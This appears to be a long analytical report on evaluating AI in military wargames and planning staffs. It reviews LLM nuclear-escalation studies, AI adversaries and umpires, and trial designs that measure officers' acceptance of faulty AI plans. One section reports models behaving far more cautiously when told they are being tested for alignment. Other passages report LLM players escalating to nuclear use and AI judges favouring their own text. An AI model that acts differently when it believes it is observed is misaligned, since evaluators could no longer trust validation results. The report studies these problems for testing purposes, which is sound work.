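The first studies of LLMs in simulated crises used models that are now long out of date. Rivera and colleagues (2024) scored LLMs on escalation in simplified conflicts and found that several tended to escalate. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) later adapted their design to examine legal and moral risks in military decisions. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) reported that models gave inconsistent answers in simulated crises. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts.

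The most discussed recent experiment appears in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

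At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), and players made strategic nuclear threats in 76 per cent. No player chose any of the eight options that involved concessions. The mildest action anyone took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. A player deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in one game. It also happened in two others, when a rule that simulates accidents raised GPT-5.2's already extreme action to the top of the scale.

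The rules reward escalation. The side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game. One side's gain is the other's loss, so a player who concedes can only fall behind. The models saw descriptions of the options without their numerical values, but they also saw the results of earlier turns and could have learned from them which options gained territory.

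The scenario texts also discourage concessions. In one, allies will defect if the player backs down. In another, success requires "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent is ready. The absence of concessions is therefore weak evidence of what these models would do in a crisis that both sides could lose by fighting.

Payne's results are also a good reply to this objection. The rules made escalation profitable but didn't force it, since different models behaved very differently under them. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. That must be the one game of the 21 without tactical nuclear use.

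However, GPT-5.2 behaved very differently from one scenario to another. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the effect of the deadlines can't be fully separated from the effect of the scenarios. In two of the four scenarios with deadlines, the player was told that its state or regime faced destruction.

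The results shouldn't be read as a forecast. Payne based the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1958 to 1962. The real crises over Berlin and Cuba in those years ended without nuclear use. If each had carried a 95 per cent risk of nuclear use, the chance of avoiding it in both would have been 0.25 per cent (0.05²). The comparison is rough because the scenarios were invented. Payne doesn't claim to predict wars. He argues that such simulations become useful only once researchers have calibrated them against known patterns of human reasoning, and he says 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

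### Objectives or training text

League and Dawson expected the escalation that Rivera's team and Payne had reported, but in the trial described earlier they saw nuclear use only after giving one side an explicit objective, although the first version did include nuclear demonstrations. They suggest that escalation depends on the game's objectives rather than the model's disposition. They add that their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways: players began without set goals and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They don't know which difference mattered.

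With so few runs, the result could also be due to luck. Suppose there were three games before the change and three after it, with nuclear use only in the last three. If the change had no effect, all three nuclear games would still fall after it one time in 20. The result is suggestive, but too weak for a sponsor to base a policy on.

Panda and Reddie offer a different explanation, based on LLMs' training text. The classic works on nuclear strategy analyse threats, commitment and resolve, while much less has been written about ending a war after limited nuclear use. A model's training data therefore contains many arguments for escalating and few for stopping. Panda and Reddie also credit Payne with the hypothesis that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human raters reward the answers they prefer, makes models escalate. Payne's paper suggests nearly the opposite, that this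 training made GPT-5.2 restrained up to a threshold, which a deadline could push it past.

The training-text explanation is plausible, but so far it has been used to account for both recklessness and caution. In a NATO wargame described below, experts found an LLM playing Russia too cautious, and the organisers attributed this partly to training text, which they said leads models towards rational, consensus-style answers. The explanation needs to predict which behaviour a given game will produce.

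A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several changes, could separate these explanations. Designers would vary three features of one crisis game:

- whether a player receives an explicit objective or sets its own
- whether it picks from a menu or writes its own moves
- whether the scoring rewards the side that escalates further

This gives eight versions. A model plays each version 25 times, for 200 games in total, and the effect of each feature comes from comparing 100 of those games with the other 100. The margin of error on that comparison is at most about 14 percentage points, so a 30-point effect of objectives would be hard to miss. People would need weeks to play that many games, but League and Dawson say AI players can complete hundreds of runs in hours.

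To test whether the training text affects escalation, researchers need to change the model and keep the game the same. They could take two copies of an open model, train one further on histories of how wars ended and the other on the same amount of unrelated text, and have both play all eight versions of the game. If the first copy escalates less, the training text does affect escalation. A human control group would also help, because if people escalate as often as the models in the same game, the rules alone may explain the escalation.

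Both explanations may be partly right. An objective such as "resolve the dispute on your terms" could prompt a model to use the coercive reasoning it learned in training. In that case, the objective would have a large effect on some models and a small effect on others, and there are already signs of this in Payne's results.

### What one sentence can change

A small change in wording can alter a model's behaviour as much as a change in rules. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), Chupilkin asked 20 models, including several released this year, to imagine leading a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompt described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost each as low or high. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times, then did so again with the sentence "You are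 tested for alignment with human values" added at the start of the prompt.

The extra sentence reduced willingness in all 20 models, and the average fell from 20.7 to 7.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 26.8 to 0.06. A wargame player that behaved like that would hardly ever start a war, so it would be useless as an aggressor.

The sentence also changed which facts most affected the models' answers. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect for 17 models, while with it, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12. Chupilkin shows that this happened mainly because success and domestic support lost influence, and the evidence that models gave more weight to civilian deaths is uncertain. Looking only at the average would suggest that the sentence had made the models more careful about killing civilians, which would be wrong for many of them.

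The experiment is limited evidence about wargames because the models rated a one-paragraph summary and never faced an opponent. It also had no version with a neutral extra sentence, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from mentioning a test and how much from mentioning human values. But it gives testers good reason to worry that an AI player will behave differently in validation than in the game. Testers should use the exact prompt the AI player will get in the game, and check whether words such as "test", "exercise" or "simulation" change its moves.

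The low average without the extra sentence is also evidence that LLMs don't always favour war. These models had no territory to win and no deadline, and most of their scores fell well short of strong support for war.

### Comparisons with human players

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave experts and LLMs the same crisis between the United States and China. Players acted as deputy cabinet officials advising the president. One of their decisions was whether to let a carrier group's new AI defence system fire on its own. According to the briefing, the system had passed all its tests but had never been used in a crisis, and full autonomy would make it 25 to 30 per cent more effective.

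Models and experts behaved similarly on about half of the 21 possible actions, and the differences depended on the model and its instructions. Payne summarises the study as finding that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Both descriptions matter to a sponsor because a model can match people on most routine choices and still differ on whether to open fire.

A more recent comparison, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), found less aggression. It used four simulations that student groups had played on US university courses, covering the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire. Each group represented a country or organisation and made one economic, one security and one political choice per round from a fixed list. Six LLMs then received the same material and options.

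In the first round, the models matched the students' choices 25 to 54 per cent of the time, with Gemini and Claude closest. In the second round, they matched 16 to 33 per cent of the time. Solopova and colleagues conclude that models resemble people at first and diverge as a crisis develops.

The second-round scores are no better than guessing. Each choice had three to six options, so a player who picked at random would match the students between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. These scores don't show that the models reacted to events differently from the students. The students discussed the first-round results before choosing again, whereas the published prompt calls for one model to choose for every country and to give both rounds of choices in a single answer. If the researchers used the prompt as printed, the models made their second-round choices without knowing what the students had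 just learned, which may explain the drop in agreement.

The study also appears to have only one student decision to compare with each model decision, so it can't show how often two groups of students would have agreed. Agreement among the models was 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It fell only to 0.39 when the students were included, which suggests the students agreed with the models nearly as much as the models agreed with each other.

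Both students and models chose more severe actions in the second round, but the models' stated reasons emphasised stability, cooperation and avoiding risk. Solopova and colleagues see this as a limitation, because a player that reasons this way may represent a hostile power badly. Their evidence is weaker for reasons than for actions. GPT-4o sorted the explanations into categories, and the category for stability and de-escalation also included deterrence and signalling to adversaries. A model that justified a show of force as deterrence could therefore be counted as favouring de-escalation.

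Many experiments still have no human comparison. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which had eight models bargain over Greenland, acknowledges that it lacks one and recommends having policy students or experts play the same game with the same eight actions and role instructions. This is a good remedy because it is practical for a game with few actions and would show whether a surprising result comes from the models or from the game.

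### An AI adversary in the Arctic

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025 to evaluate an AI player. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries played against ChatGPT, which took the role of Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard with a naval escort. ChatGPT received the same scenario as the NATO players and made one decision per turn for five turns. Its prompt gave weights to Russian institutions and subtracted points for the risk of escalation.

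The AI player combined armed coast guard ships, export cuts, staged media footage and invented legal claims while staying below the level of open war. When Norway tried to board the platform, the response split the NATO players between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the public argument. The attachés and four outside experts on Russia recognised much of this as typical Russian behaviour.

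The experts also found the AI player too logical. It never made a nuclear threat or used the personal pressure between leaders that they associate with Putin. Wolfe gives the prompt's escalation penalty as one likely cause. The prompt also contained nothing about Putin's appetite for risk. The game is weak evidence of whether ChatGPT is cautious by nature, because the designers had rewarded caution.

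Some of the AI player's moves contained factual errors. It based a "scientific safety zone" on a maritime convention that provides for no such thing, an error the Latvian attaché noticed during play. It also offered Poland better terms for Russian liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. These mistakes reached the report even though a gamemaster was checking each move for obvious errors and impossibilities. Wolfe recommends adding gamemaster review or automated checks, but a second light check may miss the same errors as the first. A reviewer with a list of treaties and trade flows to look up would be more likely to catch them.

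Wolfe judges that the AI player did well at forcing the hard choices that a human red team would have forced. But no human red team played the game for comparison, and the experts knew they were judging an AI. A fairer test would give them a mixture of moves by the AI player and by human Russia specialists, without saying which was which.

Even that test would measure how closely the AI player matches what Western experts expect of Russia. An LLM trained on such experts' writing may reproduce their expectations, including the mistaken ones. Wolfe proposes adding sensitivity to humiliation and a taste for brinkmanship to the next prompt. The same experts would probably like the result better, but their approval would no longer be independent evidence because the designers would have used their comments to build the player. It would be better to test the player with other experts, or against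 a crisis that happened after the model's training ended.

According to the report, validating the accuracy of such behaviour "remains inherently difficult". The game may still have been good enough for its purpose, which was to provoke discussion among allies. Human red teams are expensive, hard to assemble and biased in their own ways. League and Dawson argue that AI players should be judged against human play rather than perfection, and a sponsor who demands proof that a teaching game can predict will reject a useful tool.

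### AI umpires

An umpire's errors affect both sides and every later turn, yet there is less research on AI umpires than on AI players. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) identifies the umpiring of AI-refereed games as a gap in the literature. Designers are nonetheless already using AI umpires, both in the Army War College's trial and in games listed by Wargaming Weekly, such as *The Great Awakening*.

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway ran an experiment called Frontlines of Rasputitsa on 28 November 2025. According to the centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025), the experiment assessed LLMs as umpires, player assistants, faction commanders and scenario writers in the same game. Testing these roles together shows how they interact, but it makes the umpire harder to judge, because a strange result may have come from the scenario, the faction commander or the umpire's ruling.

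The closest evidence concerns LLMs that grade other LLMs' answers. *Thumb on the scale* describes work from 2023 in which GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time on a set of chatbot conversations. The same work found that the order in which two answers appear can sway LLM judges, and that they tend to favour longer answers and text they wrote themselves.

Each of these biases could decide a wargame. An umpire that reads Blue's orders first may favour one side on every turn. A team that uses a chatbot to expand its orders may beat a team with a better but shorter plan. Self-preference is a particular concern for platforms such as Snow Globe, described in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), which can use LLMs both to play a side and to evaluate the outcome. If the same model does both jobs against a human team, it may favour its own moves when it evaluates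 the outcome.

The War College's umpire compared the teams' plans with the course material, so students who repeated the course's vocabulary might have gained an advantage. War Room reports no sign that they did, but this would be easy to test.

Testers can write the same move in two styles, one terse and one polished, and have the AI umpire rule on both. Suppose they do this for 40 moves and the ruling changes in 12, with 10 changes favouring the polished version. If style made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time. Human umpires should rule on the same pairs, because they may favour polished orders too. Testers must also keep the content identical, because an umpire can rightly favour a clear order over a vague one that is harder for a subordinate to carry out.

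Testers need to check consistency separately by having the umpire rule on the same position many times. If it gives Blue the beach in 14 of 20 rulings, the ruling in any single game depends partly on chance. Some chance belongs in a wargame, but the designers should control it. One way is to have the LLM state the odds and let a random-number generator decide the result. Testers can then check whether the odds stay about the same across runs. Consistency alone doesn't validate the umpire, because one that always gives the same wrong odds will pass this test.

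Comparison with an expert panel comes closest to validation, although *Thumb on the scale* stresses that wargame umpires often rule on questions with no correct answer. Plain agreement can mislead. Suppose a panel rules that 80 of 100 moves succeed. An umpire that approves every move agrees with the panel 80 per cent of the time without having judged anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

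Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For the umpire that approves everything, both are 0.80, so κ is 0. If another umpire approves 80 of the 100 moves, as the panel did, and agrees with the panel on 76 rulings, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. This umpire's raw agreement is slightly lower, but it agrees with the panel more often than chance would predict.

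The experts should rule separately, as when officers score plans, and the AI umpire should be judged against how much they disagree. If two experts' estimates of losses typically differ by 15 percentage points, an AI umpire that differs from them by 12 is doing as well as another expert would. Where the experts disagree widely, the umpire should report that the outcome is uncertain. *Thumb on the scale* notes that recent work on panels of AI judges gives the judges no way to report uncertainty.

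Several AI umpires may do better than one. *Thumb on the scale* describes a 2024 study in which a panel of smaller models from different developers showed less bias than a single large model and agreed more closely with people. Taking the median of the panel's estimates protects against one bad umpire, but not against a mistake that most of the panel shares. For example, if one of five models fails and the panel estimates losses at 20, 22, 25, 27 and 100 per cent, the average is about 39 per cent, while the median is 25 per cent.

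### A checklist for games

These checks apply to any game with an AI player or umpire if someone intends to use the results. The first three checks and the use of a second model require little beyond computing time. The human control group is expensive, so a sponsor with a small budget should use it for the most important decision in the game, such as the first use of force. The procedure described earlier for planning tools also applies to the number of runs and the official decision to accept the tool.

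| Check | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Play the same game, or rule on the same position, many times with nothing changed | The main result appears in some runs and not in others, but the summary describes one run |
| Changed wording | Reword the briefing, polish or shorten the moves, swap the order of the sides, and add or remove any mention of a test | Moves or rulings change although the facts have not |
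| Changed objectives | Run the game with and without a set goal, a deadline and a reward for escalating | The finding appears only under one set of rules |
| Human control group | Have suitable people play with the same briefing and options, and measure how much they differ from each other | The AI differs from people more than people differ among themselves |
| Second model | Repeat the game with a model from another developer, and never let one model both play and umpire | The finding belongs to one model |
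| Written limit | State before the game which of the three claims the evidence can support, and print this on every summary | A briefing uses "Russia would" where the evidence supports only "this model, in this game, did" |

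## Testing the staff and the tool together

A commander needs to know how many bad plans will get past the staff, and a test of the tool alone cannot answer that. Suppose, with invented figures, that Tool A gets 10 per cent of its plans seriously wrong and its reviewers accept 20 per cent of the faulty ones. Tool B gets only 3 per cent wrong, but its reviewers have relaxed and accept 60 per cent. The share of all plans that are faulty and still win approval is

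bad plans passed = tool's fault rate × fault-acceptance rate

This is 0.10 × 0.20 = 2.0 per cent for Tool A and 0.03 × 0.60 = 1.8 per cent for Tool B.

Tool A produces 100 faulty plans in every 1,000 and Tool B produces 30, but the number that reach the troops falls only from 20 to 18. If Tool B's reviewers had caught the same share of faulty plans as Tool A's, only 6 would have got through. If they accepted more than two-thirds of the faulty plans, instead of the current 60%, Tool B would put more bad plans into use than Tool A. Tool B is still the better tool at these figures, because its staff have to replace only 12 faulty plans per 1,000, compared with 80 for Tool A.

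Counting the bad plans that get through would take far too long. Testers would need about 73,000 plans from each tool to have a four-in-five chance of telling a rate of 2.0 per cent from one of 1.8. Measuring the two factors separately takes much less work. The fault rate comes from testing the tool alone, as described earlier. To measure the fault-acceptance rate, testers give reviewers plans with seeded faults, which are deliberate errors. About 30 faulty plans per group are enough to tell a rate of 20 per cent from one of 60. This method works only if the seeded faults are about as hard to spot as the tool's own.

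A simulation supports the case for testing people and software together. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) modelled a vehicle crossing a minefield. A drone scans the road ahead, a person or an AI judges whether it is clear, and a person or an AI picks the next road. Changing how the person and the AI shared the work changed the results significantly, even though the AI's technical performance was held constant. The results of some combinations did not fall between those of the person alone and the AI alone. Enlarging the map while keeping the same density of mines also changed how some arrangements compared with others.

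The people in this experiment were also simulated. The researchers programmed the simulated approver to require less confidence from the AI after each correct decision and more after hitting a mine, so the relaxation was an assumption of the model. The results show that the division of work can matter a great deal, but a commander can't use them to predict how far real officers will relax.

### What the official guidance asks for

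Since December 2024, Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, on operational tests of AI-enabled systems, has required testers to evaluate the human-machine team as well as the AI model (DoD, 2024). The topics include how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. This last item comes close to a fault-acceptance rate, although testers choose the formula and the pass mark.

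The manual also excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, so it doesn't apply to the chatbots that most staff officers can now use, though testers can still borrow its list. DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) is a guidebook for the developmental tests that come before operational ones. It includes calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas to test early, because problems found later require costly rework.

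*JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), the British Ministry of Defence's rules for dependable AI, explicitly covers the development of courses of action (COAs). It exempts common office tools where the resulting material carries little risk, but this exemption is unlikely to cover a brigade's battle plan. Projects must involve users in testing, including after software updates, and must set acceptance criteria for human factors. When an AI gives advice, projects should also identify the user's other sources of information to understand how much the AI may influence the decision, an influence that a trial can measure directly.

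### Running the trial

Testers need results from three conditions on comparable problems: the staff alone, the tool alone, and the staff with the tool. The staff-alone results show whether the tool helps. They also supply the baseline for arguing, as MOD allows, that an AI is acceptable if it adds no risk compared with the human process it replaces. The tool-alone results show whether staff review does better than accepting every plan unread.

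A staff shouldn't plan the same problem twice, because it will remember its first answer. One staff can therefore plan the first set of problems alone and the second with the tool, while another staff plans the first set with the tool and the second alone. Experts then grade all the final plans blind, as in the tests of the tool.

On some problems, officers should record their own judgement before they see the tool's advice. They might choose one of three routes and state how sure they are, then see the tool's choice and decide whether to change their answer. Otherwise nobody can tell whether an officer who ended up right needed the tool. But asking for a first answer changes behaviour, since it gives the officer a position to defend, as the West Point cadets had. If staff will see the tool's draft first in service, they should also see it first on the remaining problems, or the results will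 look too good.

The participants should be the people who will use the tool. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) defines operational testing as measuring whether a system can accomplish its mission with representative personnel in the planned environment. For a planning tool, that means testing it with newly arrived captains as well as the enthusiasts who asked for it. They should have the usual number of plans to read and interruptions to handle, and do some of the work at night.

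The staff should also follow their unit's real procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures can require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, which can cause harm even if no individual is biased. They suggest team experiments to study this.

Testers should set the time limits and assign them to plans at random. If officers choose their own pace, the results will be misleading, because an officer who finds a fault spends extra minutes writing it up. Comparing limits would also add data to a debate that has little. ARI, for instance, wants Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon engages, arguing that with less time a supervisor can become a rubber stamp. Planners need minutes rather than seconds, but the number they need can also be measured.

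Whoever runs the trial has to fix the pass mark and the number of participants beforehand, so that nobody can keep adding staffs until the result looks good. The pass mark should limit both the bad plans passed and the sound plans rejected, because a staff could meet a limit on bad plans alone by rejecting everything. A headquarters might require that the upper end of the range for bad plans passed is below 3 per cent and that reviewers reject no more than 15 per cent of sound plans.

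### Planting the faults

The faults should range from obvious to hard to find. These examples are for a road resupply plan.

| Kind of fault | Example | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | A 60-tonne vehicle crosses a bridge that the same page rates at 40 tonnes | Read the page |
| One check | The fuel total covers only the outward journey | Compare the total with the route |
| Subtle | Two convoys with workable timetables need the same narrow road at the same hour | Compare two annexes |
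| Omission | The plan has no means of recovering broken-down vehicles | Think of something the plan never mentions |

The best source of faults is the tool's own failures in the earlier tests. Faults that testers invent may be easier to spot, especially if an edit leaves a total that no longer adds up. Each faulty plan should contain one serious fault, so that testers know which fault the reviewer accepted. A few experienced officers should first search the plans with no time limit. If none of them finds a particular fault, a hurried captain has little chance of finding it, and the testers should either replace it or record that review can't be expected to stop faults of that kind.

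Reviewers should have to name the fault in the plan. An officer who rejects a bad plan because its route looks dull has stopped it by luck, and testers should count such cases separately. Rewriting other parts of the plan does not count as catching the fault.

Testers need to compare omissions made with the tool against those the staff make alone, because people also forget things without it. Suppose that staffs leave out vehicle recovery in 20 per cent of their own plans but fail to notice its absence in 45 per cent of the tool's plans. The tool then accounts for about 25 percentage points of the omissions.

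A few of the sound plans should contain something unusual but correct, such as a detour that looks wasteful but avoids a weak bridge. Otherwise, officers can do well on the test by rejecting anything odd. Testers must also keep a list of every planted fault and destroy the faulty plans afterwards, in case someone copies one into a real order.

### The measures, with an invented result

Suppose that 24 officers each review 12 resupply plans, of which 8 are sound and 4 contain a planted fault, one of each kind. The time limit is 5 minutes for half of the plans and 15 minutes for the rest. Each officer also makes 8 route choices, giving a first answer before seeing the tool's. Testers arrange for the tool to be wrong on half of these choices.

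| Measure | Formula | Result | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-acceptance rate | faulty plans accepted / faulty plans reviewed | 24/96 = 25% | 14–36% |
| Rejection of correct advice | sound plans rejected / sound plans reviewed | 24/192 = 12.5% | 5–20% |
| Change after right advice | changes to the tool's answer / cases with the first answer wrong and the tool right | 28/40 = 70% | 55–85% |
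| Change after wrong advice | changes to the tool's answer / cases with the first answer right and the tool wrong | 14/56 = 25% | 12–38% |

One officer's decisions tend to resemble each other, so the ranges use the correction given earlier for repeated answers, with ρ = 0.2. The ranges are still somewhat too narrow if several officers review the same plans, because a badly chosen fault then affects many results at once.

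The two rates for changing an answer count only cases in which the officer initially disagreed with the tool, which avoids the counting problem in the cadet study. Officers who use the tool well often change their answers after right advice and rarely do so after wrong advice. If both rates are high, they are deferring to the tool, and if both are low, they are ignoring it.

When tested alone, the tool in this example produced 3 faulty plans in 60, a fault rate of 5 per cent. The estimated rate of bad plans passed is therefore 0.05 × 0.25 = 1.25 per cent. Both factors are uncertain, and a standard approximation gives a range from about 0.4 to 4 per cent. The upper end exceeds the 3 per cent limit, so the tool and staff have not yet passed the test. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 60 tests of the tool, so the easiest remedy is to test it on more problems. If its fault rate stayed at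 5 per cent, about 130 problems in all would bring the upper end down to 3 per cent.

The average hides large differences between kinds of fault. Suppose there were 24 faults of each kind, and the officers accepted 1 of the obvious faults, 4 of those that needed one check, 8 of the subtle ones and 11 of the omissions. If half of the tool's own faults are subtle and half are omissions, the officers would accept about 40 per cent of them, and the estimate of bad plans passed would rise to 2 per cent. Testers should weight the results by how often the tool makes each kind of fault.

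Bad plans also enter use by another route, because the staff have to replace every plan they reject. Let *f* be the tool's fault rate, *a* the fault-acceptance rate, *r* the rate of rejecting sound plans and *h* the fault rate of the staff's own plans. The share of faulty plans in use is then

*fa* + [*f*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *f*)*r*] × *h*

Suppose 4 of 40 staff-alone plans were faulty, so *h* is 10 per cent. The officers reject about 15.6 per cent of all the tool's plans, and their replacements add 1.56 per cent of faulty plans to the 1.25 per cent they missed in review. In total, 2.8 per cent of the final plans are faulty, compared with 5 per cent for the tool alone and 10 per cent for the staff alone. But more than half of these faulty plans are replacements, and most replacements are for plans that were sound. If the officers rejected only 2 per cent of the sound plans, the total would fall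 to about 1.8 per cent. Training the officers to be more suspicious could easily raise the total.

Testers measure review time as the minutes from opening a plan to deciding on it, and report the median for each time limit. In the invented trial, officers with 15 minutes used a median of 9. They accepted 9 of 48 faulty plans, compared with 15 of 48 when they had 5 minutes. The difference of 12.5 percentage points has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, so it could be due to chance. Confirming a difference of that size would take about 184 faulty plans at each limit, nearly four times as many.

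Confidence needs comparing with accuracy. Officers state how sure they are of each final route choice, from 0 to 100 per cent, and testers calculate

confidence gap = mean confidence − percentage of answers that were right

If officers were 80 per cent sure of their choices on average but right in 126 of 192, or 66 per cent, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 14 points. This is partly because the tool was wrong far more often in the trial than it would be in service. A more useful comparison is between officers' average confidence when they were right and when they were wrong. If those figures are 82 and 76 per cent, confidence is a poor guide to which answers are right.

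### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

Questionnaires are cheap, and the armed forces use them widely. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Short, Cady and colleagues, describes a US Army laboratory's work on standards for measuring calibrated trust in AI-enabled weapons. The laboratory collected trust measures, including a survey, from more than 80 soldiers in settings from table-top exercises to force-on-force events.

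People's stated trust in AI may be only weakly related to how they act on its advice. In the comparison by Kahn and colleagues, cadets and young civilians had almost the same average trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the civilians followed wrong advice about twice as often. A person's attitude to AI also didn't help predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers had accounted for other differences, though their estimate doesn't rule out a modest effect. The questions were about AI in general, and questions about a particular tool might predict behaviour better.

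Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether that trust was well calibrated. An officer who rates their trust in a tool at 9 out of 10 is well calibrated only if the tool deserves that much trust, which the rating can't establish. DoD's manual lists confidence between the user and the system as one topic for evaluation, but a tester who relied on that item alone could pass a staff that was highly confident in a bad tool. Questionnaires are more useful after the trial, to find out why officers accepted particular faults.

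### How a trial can flatter the reviewers

People miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it is best known from visual searches, such as checking X-rayed luggage for weapons. When almost every bag is harmless, screeners stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before they raise an alarm. Reading a plan is a different task, but an officer who has read thirty sound plans in a row could easily fall into both habits.

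A third of the plans in the invented trial were faulty, but only one in twenty would be in service. If the fault-acceptance rate rose from 25 to 50 per cent when faults became that rare, the share of all plans that were faulty but accepted would double from 1.25 to 2.5 per cent. The effect may also partly explain why Tool B's reviewers relaxed, since its faults are much rarer than Tool A's.

At the realistic fault rate, collecting 96 reviews of faulty plans would require 1,920 reviews in all, or 12 hours per officer at 9 minutes per review. A shorter check is to give each officer 20 plans with a single fault among them, which takes 3 hours. The resulting 24 reviews of faulty plans would be enough to detect a jump from 25 to 60 per cent, but not a rise from 25 to 35. This part should come first, because officers who have just met four faults in 12 plans will be looking for more. A unit can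 keep measuring the rate after the trial by planting occasional faults in its daily work.

Officers who know they are being tested for vigilance will be more vigilant, and those who volunteer may already be more careful or more interested than their peers. Of the 529 cadets invited to the West Point experiment, 236 completed it, in return for a tiny amount of course credit. Testers can reduce both problems by running the trial inside an exercise that the whole staff must attend anyway. They can get the staff's consent in advance to planted faults at some point in the year, without saying when, and explain everything afterwards. British testers would need to clear such a plan first, because the MOD requires research with human participants to follow its rules. Being watched will still have some effect, so the measured fault-acceptance rate is best read as a low estimate.

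Six officers around one screen provide fewer than six independent reviews, because they influence one another. If three officers who each accept 40 per cent of faults check a plan independently, all three will accept a given fault only 6.4 per cent of the time (0.4³). If two of them follow whoever speaks first, the rate stays at 40 per cent. A trial in which eight six-person staffs each review 12 plans therefore produces 96 team decisions, not 576 individual ones, from a sample of only eight staffs. If each officer wrote down a private verdict before the discussion, testers could see how independent the officers' judgements are, and whether discussion helps the staff find the fault or persuades the one officer who had seen it to accept the plan.

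## Interface designs that reduce uncritical acceptance

When officers review a plan, the first opinion given can sway the rest, and most planning tools show a recommendation before any officer has spoken. Designers can reduce this influence by changing what appears on the screen, the order in which it appears and what the user must do before approving a plan. In experiments, several such changes have helped people resist wrong advice, though none came close to eliminating the problem. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, aviation and online puzzles rather than military planning.

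### Evidence without a recommendation

A command display gives the user an instruction, while a status display describes the situation and leaves the decision to the user. For a supply convoy, a command display might show "Take route B", while a status display might show that the bridge on route A is rated at 40 tonnes and the heaviest vehicle weighs 60 tonnes.

Sarter and Schroeder compared status displays with command displays in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001). Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. Pilots with either display did better than those with no aid when the information was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. The harm from inaccurate information was greatest with command displays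 and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice unless the aid is perfectly reliable. With only nine pilots per group, the size of the difference is uncertain.

A more recent experiment gives a reason to keep the recommendation. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 trauma clinicians to judge 12 simulated cases each, deciding whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians heard a spoken report of about 90 seconds on each case, then had 30 more seconds to finish answering. They judged some cases without AI, some with a display that organised the findings and highlighted abnormal ones, and some with the same display plus recommendations, a quarter of which were wrong.

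Without AI, the clinicians were right about 55 per cent of the time. Information and recommendations together multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.8. Information alone multiplied them by 1.26, an increase that could be due to chance. The difference between the two displays could also be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that adding recommendations is better. Neither display made the clinicians slower.

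A status display can also fail because people ignore it, as the Australian trainee officers apparently did with labels on video clips. The display itself can be wrong or incomplete. One surgical resident in the trauma experiment worried that it might emphasise the wrong information. For a planning tool, the sensible compromise is to show the facts first and its preference later.

### The user's own answer first

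A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the user think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs on 199 people online. For each pictured meal, participants chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong for a quarter of the meals. In one design, participants answered before they saw the advice and could then change their answer. In another, they had to click to see the advice, and in the third, they waited 30 seconds for it.

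When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64 per cent of the time if they saw its advice and explanation immediately, and 48 per cent of the time with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time with immediate advice, 27 per cent with the forcing designs and 49 per cent with no AI. The forcing designs therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the three designs.

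Accuracy across all the meals was about the same with forcing (57 per cent) as without it (56 per cent), so if forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have hurt a little when the AI was right. The published averages imply that when the advice was correct, people found the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time with forcing and 72 per cent without it. This is a rough calculation, and the difference may be due to chance.

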